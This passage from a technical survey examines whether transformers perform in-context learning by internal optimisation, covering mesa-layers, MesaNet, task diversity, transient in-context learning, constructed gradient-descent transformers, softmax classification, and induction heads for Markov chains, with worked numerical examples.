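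and outputs $\hat\Phi_tq_t$ for the query $q_t$. The first bracket is linear attention. When the penalty is very strong, the inverse is nearly a multiple of the identity, and the layer reduces to linear attention apart from its scale.

DeltaNet, an older layer, lies between the two. It also fits $\Phi$ by squared error, but it takes only one gradient step per token and measures the error only on that token:

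$$\Phi_t=\Phi_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-\Phi_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

Suppose the keys are 1 and 2, with values 2 and 4, so that the correct weight is 2. Starting from zero, the three layers give:

| Layer | What it reduces | How | Weight found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $-v_t\Phi k_t$ on the latest token | One gradient step, size 1 | 10 |
| DeltaNet | Squared error on the latest token | One gradient step, size 0.2 | 1.68 |
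| Mesa-layer | Squared error on all tokens so far, plus a penalty | Exact solution, $1/\lambda=0.1$ | 1.96 |

Linear attention adds up products without measuring how well they fit, so its result is on the wrong scale. DeltaNet corrects its error on the current token but can lose some of its fit to earlier tokens. The mesa-layer uses all the tokens at each step.

Other recent designs, often grouped under the name test-time training, vary the same components. One makes the temporary model a small neural network with a hidden layer, and Titans adds momentum to the gradient steps. Longhorn minimises a squared error on the latest token only, while Atlas optimises over a sliding window of recent tokens. In all of these designs, engineers built an optimisation process into the architecture, and it runs on every input from the start of training.

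On the simulated systems, a transformer with one softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer had the lowest error of all models. Standard transformers came closer to its performance as they gained layers, but did not quite match it even with seven. Von Oswald and colleagues count this as further evidence for their hypothesis, because standard transformers ought to approach an exact solver's performance if they are approximating one. But the evidence is not very specific to that hypothesis, since any network that improves with depth will get closer to the best predictor for the task.

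### MesaNet: a built-in optimiser on text

The original mesa-layer was impractical for language because it had to process tokens one at a time, which wastes most of the capacity of modern chips, and because it became numerically unstable if it could forget earlier tokens. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) redesigned the layer and trained language models with about 140 million to one billion parameters on SlimPajama, a large text dataset.

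The new layer multiplies the squared error on each past token by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which depends on the text since that token. Forgetting seems to matter a great deal, since at 400 million parameters the original layer without it had a perplexity about 3.2 points (roughly 23%) higher. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty, and a value of 14 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. A single fit with equal weights suits text badly because the patterns in a text change, whereas in the simulated systems one rule held for a whole sequence.

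The layer now uses conjugate gradients, an iterative method for solving linear equations, instead of computing the inverse matrix directly. It usually runs 30 steps per query. With zero steps, the layer would be gated linear attention, which is linear attention with learned forgetting.

Von Oswald and colleagues compared MesaNet with an ordinary transformer and several recurrent models, which compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory. All the models had the same overall design and training data, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each. The table gives results after training on 50 billion tokens. Perplexity is the average over six datasets (lower is better), and recall is the average accuracy, in per cent, on six tests of finding information in the prompt.

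| Model | Perplexity, 145M | Perplexity, 400M | Perplexity, 1B | Recall, 400M | Recall, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 19.89 | 15.66 | 13.79 | 49.95 | 52.27 |
| MesaNet | 20.34 | 15.67 | 13.79 | 39.30 | 41.79 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 20.35 | 15.79 | 13.87 | 35.96 | 39.54 |
| DeltaNet | 20.49 | 16.00 | 14.05 | 35.19 | 40.46 |
| Gated linear attention | 20.62 | 16.05 | 14.03 | 36.50 | 39.64 |
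| Mamba2 | 21.73 | 16.69 | 14.58 | 32.21 | 37.67 |

MesaNet had the best averages of these recurrent models at every size, though its lead over Gated DeltaNet in perplexity was very small. It roughly equalled the transformer at the two larger sizes and was worse at the smallest. According to the paper's introduction, MesaNet has lower perplexity than transformers at all sizes on SlimPajama's validation text, but the paper's detailed results contradict this for the smallest model, where the transformer scored 15.81 and MesaNet 16.05. The transformer led by more than 10 points on recall.

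Average perplexity is a rather blunt measure here because it depends mostly on nearby text. At one billion parameters, a transformer that could attend only to the last 1,024 tokens scored 13.97, barely worse than one that could attend to all 2,048. Results by position are more informative. MesaNet predicted better than the transformer from the start of a text to somewhere beyond the 512th token, and worse after that.

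One might expect the opposite from a system that fits a model to more and more data. The likely reason is that the transformer keeps the keys and values of every token in its context, whereas each head of the mesa-layer has to summarise them in matrices of fixed size. With keys of 128 numbers, a linear map can store at most 128 independent associations exactly, and beyond that even the best fit is approximate.

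Few-shot results were mixed. With 100 examples of unscrambling words, the one-billion-parameter MesaNet scored 10.1% and the transformer 7.0%. On translation with 50 examples, the 400-million-parameter transformer scored 5.9 BLEU points and the MesaNet 3.8. These scores are all low, so they are weak evidence about how well either design learns new tasks.

There is better evidence that the optimisation itself contributes to MesaNet's predictions. When von Oswald and colleagues gave a trained model fewer solver steps, its predictions got worse, especially late in the text. But in almost every layer, only one or two heads had least-squares problems that became harder as the text grew longer. When the solver could stop once its error was small enough, the model predicted as well with about nine steps on average as it did with 30.

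These results support the claim that fitting a model to the context helps predict text. Gated linear attention stores the same sums of keys and values as MesaNet but does not solve for the best fit, and it did worse on both measures at every size in the table. MesaNet also uses much more computation and keeps a second matrix in memory, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, a rigid least-squares solver would hardly have helped if language contained nothing for it to fit.

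This does not show that ordinary transformers learn to do the same. A useful component can be hard for gradient descent to discover, or training may find another method that works as well. In MesaNet, training sets the keys, the values and the rate of forgetting, which determine the regression problems the network solves. Engineers specify the squared error and the solver. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that training discovers the objectives but not the optimisers.

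The comparison with transformers gives some reason to doubt that those trained on text contain such an optimiser. On the simulated systems, ordinary transformers approached but did not exceed the exact solver's performance, as one would expect if they were approximating it. On text, the transformer matches the exact solver in perplexity and easily beats it at recall, so it must be doing something that a least-squares fit in a fixed-size memory cannot do. Retrieving exact tokens with the softmax is the obvious candidate. The comparison is not decisive, because the best model on the simulated systems had a softmax layer to bind neighbouring tokens and MesaNet has none. An ordinary transformer could also do both, fitting a model in some heads and retrieving tokens in others.

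## How training data decides between memorised tasks and a general learning method

Von Oswald and colleagues' transformers stored a rule in their weights when the rule never changed, and fitted a rule to the context when every sequence had a new one. Text contains both kinds of pattern, so the selection view and the optimisation view could each be right for a different kind of training data.

### Regression with a limited number of tasks

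Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied training on numbers of rules between one and endlessly many. They drew $M$ weight vectors $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$ at random and built every training prompt from one of them, with new inputs and new noise each time. The problems were eight-dimensional, and each prompt held up to 16 examples. In the main experiment, the transformer trained on 128 million prompts regardless of $M$.

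Two ideal predictors mark the ends of the range. The one with the lowest possible training loss averages the $M$ stored vectors, weighting each by how well it fits the examples so far:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The other is ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2$, $\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(\sum_j x_jx_j^\top+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\sum_j x_jy_j$, which is best for new tasks drawn from the same normal distribution.

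Suppose the problem has one dimension, the only training tasks are $w=1$ and $w=3$, and the noise variance is 0.25. The prompt comes from a new task, $w=2.2$, and every example happens to be $x=1$, $y=2.2$. The two predictors then estimate:

| Examples | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.66 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.07 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 2.17 |

As the prompt grows, the memorising predictor converges on the nearest task from training, while ridge regression approaches the correct weights. Both score candidates by their squared error on the prompt, and both are Bayesian in the sense of Xie and colleagues, with different priors. The memorising predictor also optimises in a loose sense, but only over a fixed list of tasks.

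Raventós and colleagues compared a trained transformer's predictions with those of two ideal predictors, one that memorises the training tasks and one that uses ridge regression. They measured the mean squared difference from each, on both training tasks and new ones. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of training tasks, $M$, grew, its predictions gradually became closer to those of ridge regression.

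Further training had opposite effects on either side of the threshold. Below about 16,000 tasks ($2^{14}$), more prompts per task moved the transformer away from ridge regression. Above about 33,000 ($2^{15}$), more prompts per task moved it closer to ridge regression and improved its performance on tasks it had never trained on, even though the memorising predictor would have had a lower training loss.

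Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer did well on new tasks only because it could not store so many task vectors precisely. They compared it with a predictor that blurs each stored vector into a small cloud, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still outperformed it. The threshold for learning the general method also rose only from roughly $2^{14}$ to $2^{16}$ tasks as the dimension went from 8 to 32, whereas the number of vectors needed to cover every direction grows exponentially with dimension. A transformer therefore seems able to learn a general method from a fairly sparse sample of tasks.

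### Repeated, rare and relabelled items

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, asked which looser properties of the data have a similar effect, since language models do not train on prompts that each contain one neat task. Each sequence in their experiments contained eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image for the network to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so memorising the labels worked. In "bursty" sequences, the character in the final image also appeared three times among the examples, so copying its label from the context worked just as well.

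One test measured in-context learning using characters absent from training, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Another measured learning stored in the weights using familiar characters with their usual labels, but left the final character out of the examples. A higher share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened learning stored in the weights, as did increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. Giving a character several possible labels, consistent only within a sequence, also encouraged in-context learning, as did more variation in how people drew it.

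When all characters were equally common, no network did well on both tests. A network could both memorise characters and learn from context when character frequencies followed a Zipf distribution, in which the item of rank $x$ has probability proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ near 1. It memorised the ten most common characters and relied on the context for the rest. With a much larger $\alpha$, it lost the ability to learn from context.

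Chan and colleagues present their success with new characters as evidence against the view that language models only draw on examples from training. The result does count against that view, but the task requires only finding a similar image and copying its label, much as an induction head does, rather than fitting a function. The LSTMs in this study never learned from context, although LSTMs did so on Xie and colleagues' synthetic text, so different tasks can apparently require different mechanisms. Burstiness may also help for a reason specific to copying. Muşat and colleagues found that induction heads take longer to appear in longer contexts, and they suggest that clustering shortens the effective context by bringing matching items closer together.

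### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning rose, peaked and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling. This happened even when every training sequence was bursty, so the context always contained the answer. It also happened when they replaced the images with token vectors from LLaMA models.

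More characters made the decline slower, and a moderately skewed frequency distribution delayed it. Penalising large weights seemed to prevent it, at least for as long as the experiments ran. Raventós and colleagues had also found that weight decay, a closely related penalty, lowered the number of tasks at which ridge-like behaviour appeared. Results on two quite different tasks thus suggest that the general method needs smaller weights than memorisation does.

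A follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), examined what replaced in-context learning in two-layer transformers trained on sequences with only two labelled images before the query. Late in training, the networks still used the context, but they copied whichever label in the prompt training had associated with the query image. If the prompt swapped the labels of images X and Y, the network gave X its new label early in training and its old label late in training. Both labels were in the prompt, but only the early answer depended on how the prompt paired images with labels.

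The two strategies used nearly the same second layer. When the researchers put the final second-layer weights into versions of the network saved after the initial learning phase, its behaviour hardly changed. The change was in the first layer, where the heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. The second-layer induction heads remained, but the network now used them in a strategy based on stored labels. Finding induction heads in a language model therefore does not by itself show that the model learns from the pairs in a prompt.

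This final strategy is close to what the selection view describes, since the context narrows the options and the weights supply the association. But in-context learning persisted instead when one of the example images was identical to the query image, not just another drawing of the same character.

### Fit against complexity

Why would a network learn a general method first and abandon it later? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treat training as a competition between the memorising predictor $M$ and a generalising predictor $G$, which assumes the full distribution that the tasks came from. In regression, $G$ is ridge regression. On their account, a trained transformer's output is a weighted average of the two:

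$$h=p_M\,M+(1-p_M)\,G,\qquad p_M=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

After $N$ training steps on $D$ different tasks, the balance is

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\log 2\,\big(K_M(D)^{\beta}-K_G(D)^{\beta}\big)$$

The first term is the evidence from training. $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training data, and its influence grows with $N$. The second term penalises complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate $K$ by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs and taking the smallest size. The memorising predictor must store all $D$ tasks, so its size grows with $D$.

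Early in training the penalty dominates and the network behaves like $G$. Later the evidence can outweigh the penalty, and in-context learning of new tasks fades. The crossover comes when $\eta=0$, at

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\log 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity gap would quadruple the time to the crossover. More tasks also shrink $\Delta L$, because a long enough list of stored tasks covers the task space almost as well as the true distribution. If $\Delta L$ gets close to zero, the crossover may never happen in practice. The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues is based on a similar trade-off.

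The account covers three settings: regression, classifying noisy items, and predicting the next ball drawn from an urn whose mixture of colours the network has to infer. For each of 72 combinations of setting, network width, context length and task dimension, the team fitted only three numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, across saved versions of the networks from 11 training runs. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the networks' regression predictions and matched 92% of their classifications, and its rank correlation with their urn predictions was 0.97.

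These are very good results for a formula that uses no information about the weights. Some of the accuracy comes from $M$ and $G$, which already describe the two extremes, but the formula also predicted the boundary between them correctly. It applies only to sequences from the training tasks, and only in settings where two strategies explain nearly all of the model's behaviour. It does not identify the mechanism behind either strategy.

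Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens above the threshold. They found that even networks trained on many tasks drift slowly towards memorisation on the urn task, which would mean that crossing the threshold delays memorisation for a very long time but doesn't prevent it. Raventós and colleagues, however, saw no sign of this drift when they trained small regression models four times longer. Neither experiment can show what would happen with unlimited training.

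The effect of model size is also unclear. Widening the feed-forward layers made Wurgaft and colleagues' networks memorise more. In Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments, enlarging the token vectors made in-context learning last longer. These are different kinds of width, so the results need not conflict, but they make it hard to say whether to expect larger language models to memorise more or less.

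### The kind of tasks as well as their number

Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) allows the test tasks to come from a different distribution. It derives an exact formula for the test error of a simplified linear attention layer trained on regression, when the problem is very large. One part of the error depends on how the covariance of the test tasks, $C_{\text{test}}$, matches that of the training tasks, $C_{\text{train}}$.

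The full measure also depends on the number of tasks and the length of the prompts, but Letey and colleagues offer a simpler one as a guide:

$$\frac1d\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}\,C_{\text{train}}^{-1}\big)$$

Suppose the weights of the training tasks have variance 1.6 in one direction and 0.4 in another. If the test tasks have the same variances, this measure is 1. If the two variances are swapped, it rises to $\tfrac12(0.4/1.6+1.6/0.4)\approx2.1$, because the test tasks then depend mostly on a direction that mattered little in training.

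Adding training tasks lowers the error on well-matched test tasks but can raise it on badly matched ones, presumably because the layer learns more exactly which directions usually matter and neglects the others. Letey and colleagues report that their measure also predicts the error of full, nonlinear transformers on regression. The learned method is therefore general only for a particular family of tasks, and training on many tasks does not guarantee success on an unusual prompt.

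### What researchers have measured in real pretraining

Text has several of the properties that Chan and colleagues studied in their experiments. They plot the skewed word frequencies of an English corpus and cite earlier work that puts the Zipf exponent of natural languages at about 1, along with studies showing that words cluster in time. Many words have several meanings but keep one of them within a document, like the characters with several labels in the experiments.

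These are facts about words, but the threshold of Raventós and colleagues concerns tasks. As they acknowledge, it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks or measure their diversity. Translating French might be one task, or each author's style of translation might be a separate one. Depending on the choice, a corpus could contain hundreds of tasks or billions, so the figure of $2^{14}$ has no direct equivalent in text. The same problem affects the alignment measure, which requires the covariance of the tasks, and the condition that Zheng and colleagues proved for a single layer, which concerns the coordinates of the first token.

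Induction heads are easier to measure. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on English web text and also examined existing models with up to 7 billion. They estimated the number of weight updates before induction heads appear as

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

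where $B$ is the number of sequences per update and $C$ is the number of tokens per sequence. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens of text. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986, and model size made no significant difference.

Doubling the context length cuts the number of updates needed by about a third, but raises the number of tokens needed by about 30%, because each update uses twice as many. Longer contexts also cause a delay in Muşat and colleagues' simplified transformer, but the increase in tokens here is much smaller than the quadratic growth there.

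Aoyama and colleagues also selected training passages to vary how many contained repeated pairs of neighbouring tokens, while keeping $B$ and $C$ fixed. With fewer repetitions, induction heads developed more weakly, and when only 30% of the passages contained any, the heads did not develop at all. This is direct evidence that a property of real text causes one in-context mechanism to form. But that mechanism is copying, and we can infer little from repeated token pairs about whether text also contains enough varied tasks to produce something like ridge regression.

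The most direct evidence about competing strategies in large models comes from *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They tested saved versions of OLMo3, an open language model with 7 or 32 billion parameters, on prompts where a superficial pattern conflicts with the task. In one test, the prompt gives simple sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, then asks for the answer to a final sum that breaks the sequence. The larger model solved 81% of these after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

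Results on standard tests stayed steady over the same training run, so the swings were not just a general decline in the model's ability. A single further update barely changed the probabilities of its answers, and averaging five saved versions of the model reduced the swings but did not remove them. Similar swings occurred when the labels were reversed: the model sometimes followed the examples and sometimes kept to the labels' usual meaning. Larger models followed the examples more often, but a model that followed them on one dataset often did not on another.

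The small-scale theories do not easily explain these swings. The training data were in random order, so the variety of tasks hardly changed between one saved version and the next. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the balance between two strategies on a fixed set of tasks shifts in only one direction as training continues, but here it reversed twice within 40 billion tokens. Wen and colleagues suggest that the circuits behind the two behaviours compete for limited capacity, and that the specific documents in each stretch of training determine which prevails.

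To test this, they continued training the larger model on documents from stretches of the original run that had favoured one behaviour or the other. Each selection kept the model steadily on the intended behaviour, while a random selection produced the usual swings. This supports the idea that the data causes the behaviour, but the experiment was small and preliminary, with one model and one test. The test used sums the model could already do, so to ignore the misleading pattern it only had to recognise a familiar task, not fit a new function.

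## Which learning problems transformers can solve by internal optimisation

Linear regression and the simulated dynamical systems both reduce to least squares, one of the easiest fitting problems. Language also involves choosing among categories, finding a method that suits the data and working out which earlier words matter. Researchers have studied simple versions of all of these. Some of their results are constructions, and others come from small transformers that learned a similar method in training. In pretrained language models, the best-supported mechanism discussed here is copying by induction heads, which does not fit a model to the data.

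### Losses other than squared error

The most general constructions come from Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*. The prompt supplies $N$ inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and the network fits weights $w$ by reducing

$$\hat L(w)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(w^\top x_i,\,y_i)$$

where $\ell$ need not be squared error. Writing $\ell'$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, one step of gradient descent is

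$$w^{t+1}=w^t-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell'\big(w^{t\top}x_i,\,y_i\big)\,x_i$$

Von Oswald and colleagues' regression network changed the labels instead of storing temporary weights. Bai and colleagues store a copy of the temporary weights $w$ in every token, and each attention layer updates it once. A transformer with $L+1$ layers can take $L$ optimisation steps, and the last layer uses $w$ to make a prediction.

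Logistic regression, which predicts the probability that a label $y$ is 1, has the loss $\log(1+e^{s})-ys$ for $s=w^\top x$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $s$ is the predicted probability minus the label. Suppose the only example is $x=2$ with label 1, the starting weight is 0 and the step size is 1. The predicted probability is 0.5, so the first step moves the weight by $0.5\times2$ to 1, and the probability rises to 0.88. The error is now 0.12, so the second step moves the weight by $0.12\times2$ to 1.24. The process is optimisation, and not just a weighted sum of labels, because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

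In the construction, each attention head computes a function that is zero up to some point and a straight line after it. Several heads together can approximate $\ell'$ by adding these functions. For squared error, $\ell'$ is a straight line, so ridge regression needs at most three heads per layer. For logistic regression, $\ell'$ is curved and harder to approximate, and halving the allowed error takes roughly four times as many heads.

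Depth is the more serious limit. For ridge regression, the number of layers this construction needs grows in proportion to the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature of the loss to the flattest. Keeping the error below 1% of the largest possible prediction requires 20 layers if this ratio is 2, but 923 if it is 100. Fu and colleagues' 12-layer transformers worked on inputs whose variance differed by a factor of 100 between directions, so trained networks probably use a faster method.

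Two further problems need changes to the basic recipe. The Lasso, a method for problems in which only a few inputs matter, adds a penalty $\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$ to the squared error. After each gradient step, a feed-forward layer moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount and stops it there. If the amount is 0.1, weights of 0.5 and 0.05 become 0.4 and 0. The other problem is to fit a two-layer neural network

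$$\sum_k u_k\,r(v_k^\top x)$$

where $r$ is a nonlinear function and the network has to learn both the $u_k$ and the $v_k$. Here each gradient step takes two transformer layers. The guarantees are much weaker, because the loss can have several valleys and small errors in the simulated gradients can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For convex losses such as the logistic one, they only add up.

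All these constructions replace the softmax with a simpler function. Bai and colleagues also prove that a network with the lowest possible training loss on enough prompts would predict nearly as well as their constructions, but they assume that training finds the best weights.

### Choosing an algorithm from the prompt

The best penalty for ridge regression depends on the noise in the labels, which may vary from prompt to prompt. Bai and colleagues constructed a transformer that selects the penalty using the examples in the prompt. It sets some of the examples aside, fits the rest with $K$ different penalties in parallel and measures the squared error of each fit on the examples it set aside. It then averages only the fits whose error is close to the lowest. Comparing the fits takes three more layers than the fitting alone.

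In a second construction, one attention layer with six heads first checks whether the labels are all 0 or 1. The network then runs logistic regression if they are, or linear regression if they vary continuously. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, a single trained transformer handled both kinds of problem and performed nearly as well as logistic regression on the classification prompts.

The team also trained a transformer on regression problems with two noise levels (standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5). Given 20 examples, it came close to the lowest possible error at both levels and did better than ridge regression with any single penalty. Transformers trained at only one noise level did worse at the other. This is good evidence that a trained transformer can adapt its method to the data, but not that it does so by setting examples aside. The best predictor for this task is a weighted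 average of two ridge regressions, and a network could approximate that average without setting any examples aside.

If a language model worked like these constructions, the selection view and the optimisation view would both be partly right, because the prompt would select a method the model already had, and the model would use that method to fit a function it had not seen before.

### Classification with one softmax layer

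Language models choose from a fixed set of tokens, so their task is closer to classification than to regression. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) drew five random class centres on a sphere for each prompt and gave every point the label of its nearest centre. A typical prompt contained 100 labelled points in five dimensions, but not the centres.

The internal loss is cross-entropy, and the temporary classifier starts with all its weights at zero, which keeps the first gradient step simple. After that step, the prediction for a query $q$ is

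$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_i^\top q\Big)$$

where $y_i$ has a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. A single linear-attention layer can compute the sum. Replacing $x_i^\top q$ with a kernel, a function that measures similarity, gives a gradient step for a classifier with many more features than the original inputs. Dragutinović and colleagues used a kernel that falls off with distance,

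$$k(x_i,q)=\exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert x_i-q\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

For input vectors of length one, softmax attention computes this kernel and then divides by its sum over all the examples. The division can be interpreted as a learning rate that adapts to the context, since it shrinks the step when many examples lie near the query.

After training, a single linear layer closely matched one ordinary gradient step. A softmax layer usually matched the kernel version of that step in its predictions, in how sensitive those predictions were to the query, and in the general form of its weights. Some softmax layers learned the reverse strategy of attending to the examples furthest from the query and ruling out their labels.

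The adaptive learning rate mattered less than the kernel width $\sigma$. An adaptive rate helped little when the width was fixed at an unsuitable value. With the best width and a constant rate, the method was about as accurate as the trained softmax layer, but its loss was higher because it was less confident on easy prompts.

The algebra that describes this computation as gradient descent is correct, but "weighted vote" describes what the layer does at least as well. Suppose three examples have classes A, A and B and attention weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Class A gets 0.7 of the vote and class B gets 0.3. With a learned scale of 2, the final softmax gives A a probability of 0.69. Weighting votes by similarity is a standard technique related to nearest-neighbour methods. The layer takes only one step, so no later step corrects its errors. The learning rate also depends on the query, whereas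 ordinary training produces one classifier and uses it for every query. Networks with several layers might do more, but the experiments did not test them.

### Fine-tuning one transformer inside another

The temporary model could itself be a language model. In *Trainable Transformer in Transformer*, Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues (2023) designed a transformer with under 2 billion parameters that fine-tunes a 125-million-parameter transformer within a single forward pass. They estimate that earlier constructions would have needed trillions of parameters for a far simpler internal model.

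The internal loss is usually the cross-entropy of next-token prediction on the first part of the context. The large network, called the simulator, runs the small one on this text, computes the gradient, updates the small network's weights and then uses them to predict the rest:

$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\text{first part of the context};\theta)$$

The simulator stores the small network's weights as fast weights in extra vectors placed before the text. The simulator's size grows in proportion to the number of layers in the small network, and each further update adds depth.

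Exact gradients would make the simulator far larger, so the design approximates them. For layer normalisation $f$, which rescales each token's vector, it replaces the derivative in the direction $g$ with a small difference:

$$\frac{f(x+\epsilon g)-f(x)}{\epsilon}$$

This takes only two linear layers with a normalisation between them. Even with the approximations, one simulated step raised the average score of the small model, OPT-125M, by 4 to 16 percentage points over the unmodified model.

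This is optimisation in the full sense, and it shows that internal models need not be tiny compared with the network that contains them. Panigrahi and colleagues consider this a safety concern because harmful text in a prompt could train the internal model. But the simulator's weights are entirely hand-built, and nobody has shown that training on text produces anything like it. Ordinary prompts also do not have a pretrained network stored in front of them. In addition, the label for each token in the training part is the next token, so the simulator lets these tokens attend to later ones, which most language models do not allow. A model could avoid this problem by first copying each token one position forward, as in token binding, but it would then need a different design.

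### Counting in Markov chains

A Markov chain of order $k$ is a random sequence in which each token depends only on the $k$ tokens before it. If every sequence has a new table of transition probabilities, a transformer has to infer the table from the context. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, studied this task with five possible tokens and $k=2$.

When the transition probabilities for different contexts are independent and follow a standard prior, the best prediction has a simple formula. If token $m$ has followed the current context $u$ in $N_u(m)$ cases, its probability is

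$$\frac{N_u(m)+\alpha}{\sum_j\big(N_u(j)+\alpha\big)}$$

where $\alpha$ is an imaginary count of the kind that a Dirichlet prior supplies. Take three possible tokens and $\alpha=1$. If A has followed the current context three times, B once and C never, their probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

An induction head can produce the raw frequencies by attending equally to every earlier occurrence of the context and averaging what came next. D'Angelo and colleagues note that earlier work on such statistical induction heads, including *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman and colleagues, 2024), described them as counting in this way. Raw counts work poorly when the context is long compared with the data. Five tokens form 25 possible pairs, so in a sequence of 64 tokens each pair occurs about two or three times, and many continuations never occur.

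D'Angelo and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do better by counting partial matches too. In the first layer, $k$ heads copy the preceding $k$ tokens to each position. One head in the second layer then gives each earlier position a weight of $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the number of context tokens that match. Suppose one exact match of a two-token context was followed by A, and two half-matches were followed by B. If $e^\beta=3$, A gets a weight of 9 and B gets $3+3$, so A's probability is 0.6. With a very large $\beta$, only the exact match counts and A's probability is 1. A marker at the start of the sequence can supply the imaginary counts, because the head can give it a constant share of attention whatever the text.

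Speech recognition and early language modelling used the same smoothing techniques to combine statistics for n-grams (runs of $n$ tokens). Standard two-layer transformers learned the predicted attention patterns and adapted the method to the data. When contexts that shared their latest token had similar transition probabilities, the transformers gave partial matches more weight, with matches on the latest token counting most. A hand-built network with only two trainable parameters predicted equally well.

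This is some of the clearest evidence about how any small transformer works, and it suggests that the network counts. The raw frequencies minimise cross-entropy on the context, but the network computes them with a formula rather than searching for them. Gradient descent sets $\beta$ and the imaginary counts during training, and they stay fixed in the forward pass.

### Mixtures of earlier tokens, and mirror descent

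In a Markov chain the relevant tokens are always the most recent ones. In a sentence about a dog, a ball and a bird, the next word may depend on the dog and the ball but not on the bird. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, capture a little of this with sequences in which each token depends on just one of the previous $m$ tokens, chosen at random:

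$$P(y_t\mid\text{past})=\sum_{g=1}^{m}\lambda_g\,\pi(y_{t-g},y_t)$$

The table $\pi$ is the same for all sequences, so the transformer can store it in its weights. The probabilities $\lambda_g$, which determine how often the token $g$ positions back is the relevant one, are new in each sequence.

Plain counting no longer works, because the sequence does not reveal which earlier token produced each new one. The likelihood of the sequence also has no simple formula for the best $\lambda$, so the usual approach is to improve an estimate step by step. Ordinary gradient steps can produce negative probabilities or probabilities that do not add up to one. Mirror descent avoids this by measuring the size of a step in a way that suits the quantity it changes. For probabilities, it multiplies each one by an exponential factor and rescales them all:

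$$\lambda_g^{\text{new}}=\frac{\lambda_g\,e^{\eta\,\partial\ell/\partial\lambda_g}}{\sum_h\lambda_h\,e^{\eta\,\partial\ell/\partial\lambda_h}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, so the internal loss is $-\ell$.

Consider $m=2$, a starting point of $\lambda=(0.5,0.5)$ and two observed tokens. According to $\pi$, the first has a probability of 0.6 if the token one position back produced it and 0.2 if the token two back did. For the second, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3. The mixture therefore gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.25, and the gradients are

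$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\lambda_1}=\frac{0.6}{0.4}+\frac{0.2}{0.25}=2.3,\qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\lambda_2}=\frac{0.2}{0.4}+\frac{0.3}{0.25}=1.7$$

With $\eta=1/3$, the exponential factors are 2.15 and 1.76, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives $\lambda=(0.55,0.45)$. An ordinary gradient step of the same size would give 1.27 and 1.07, which are not probabilities.

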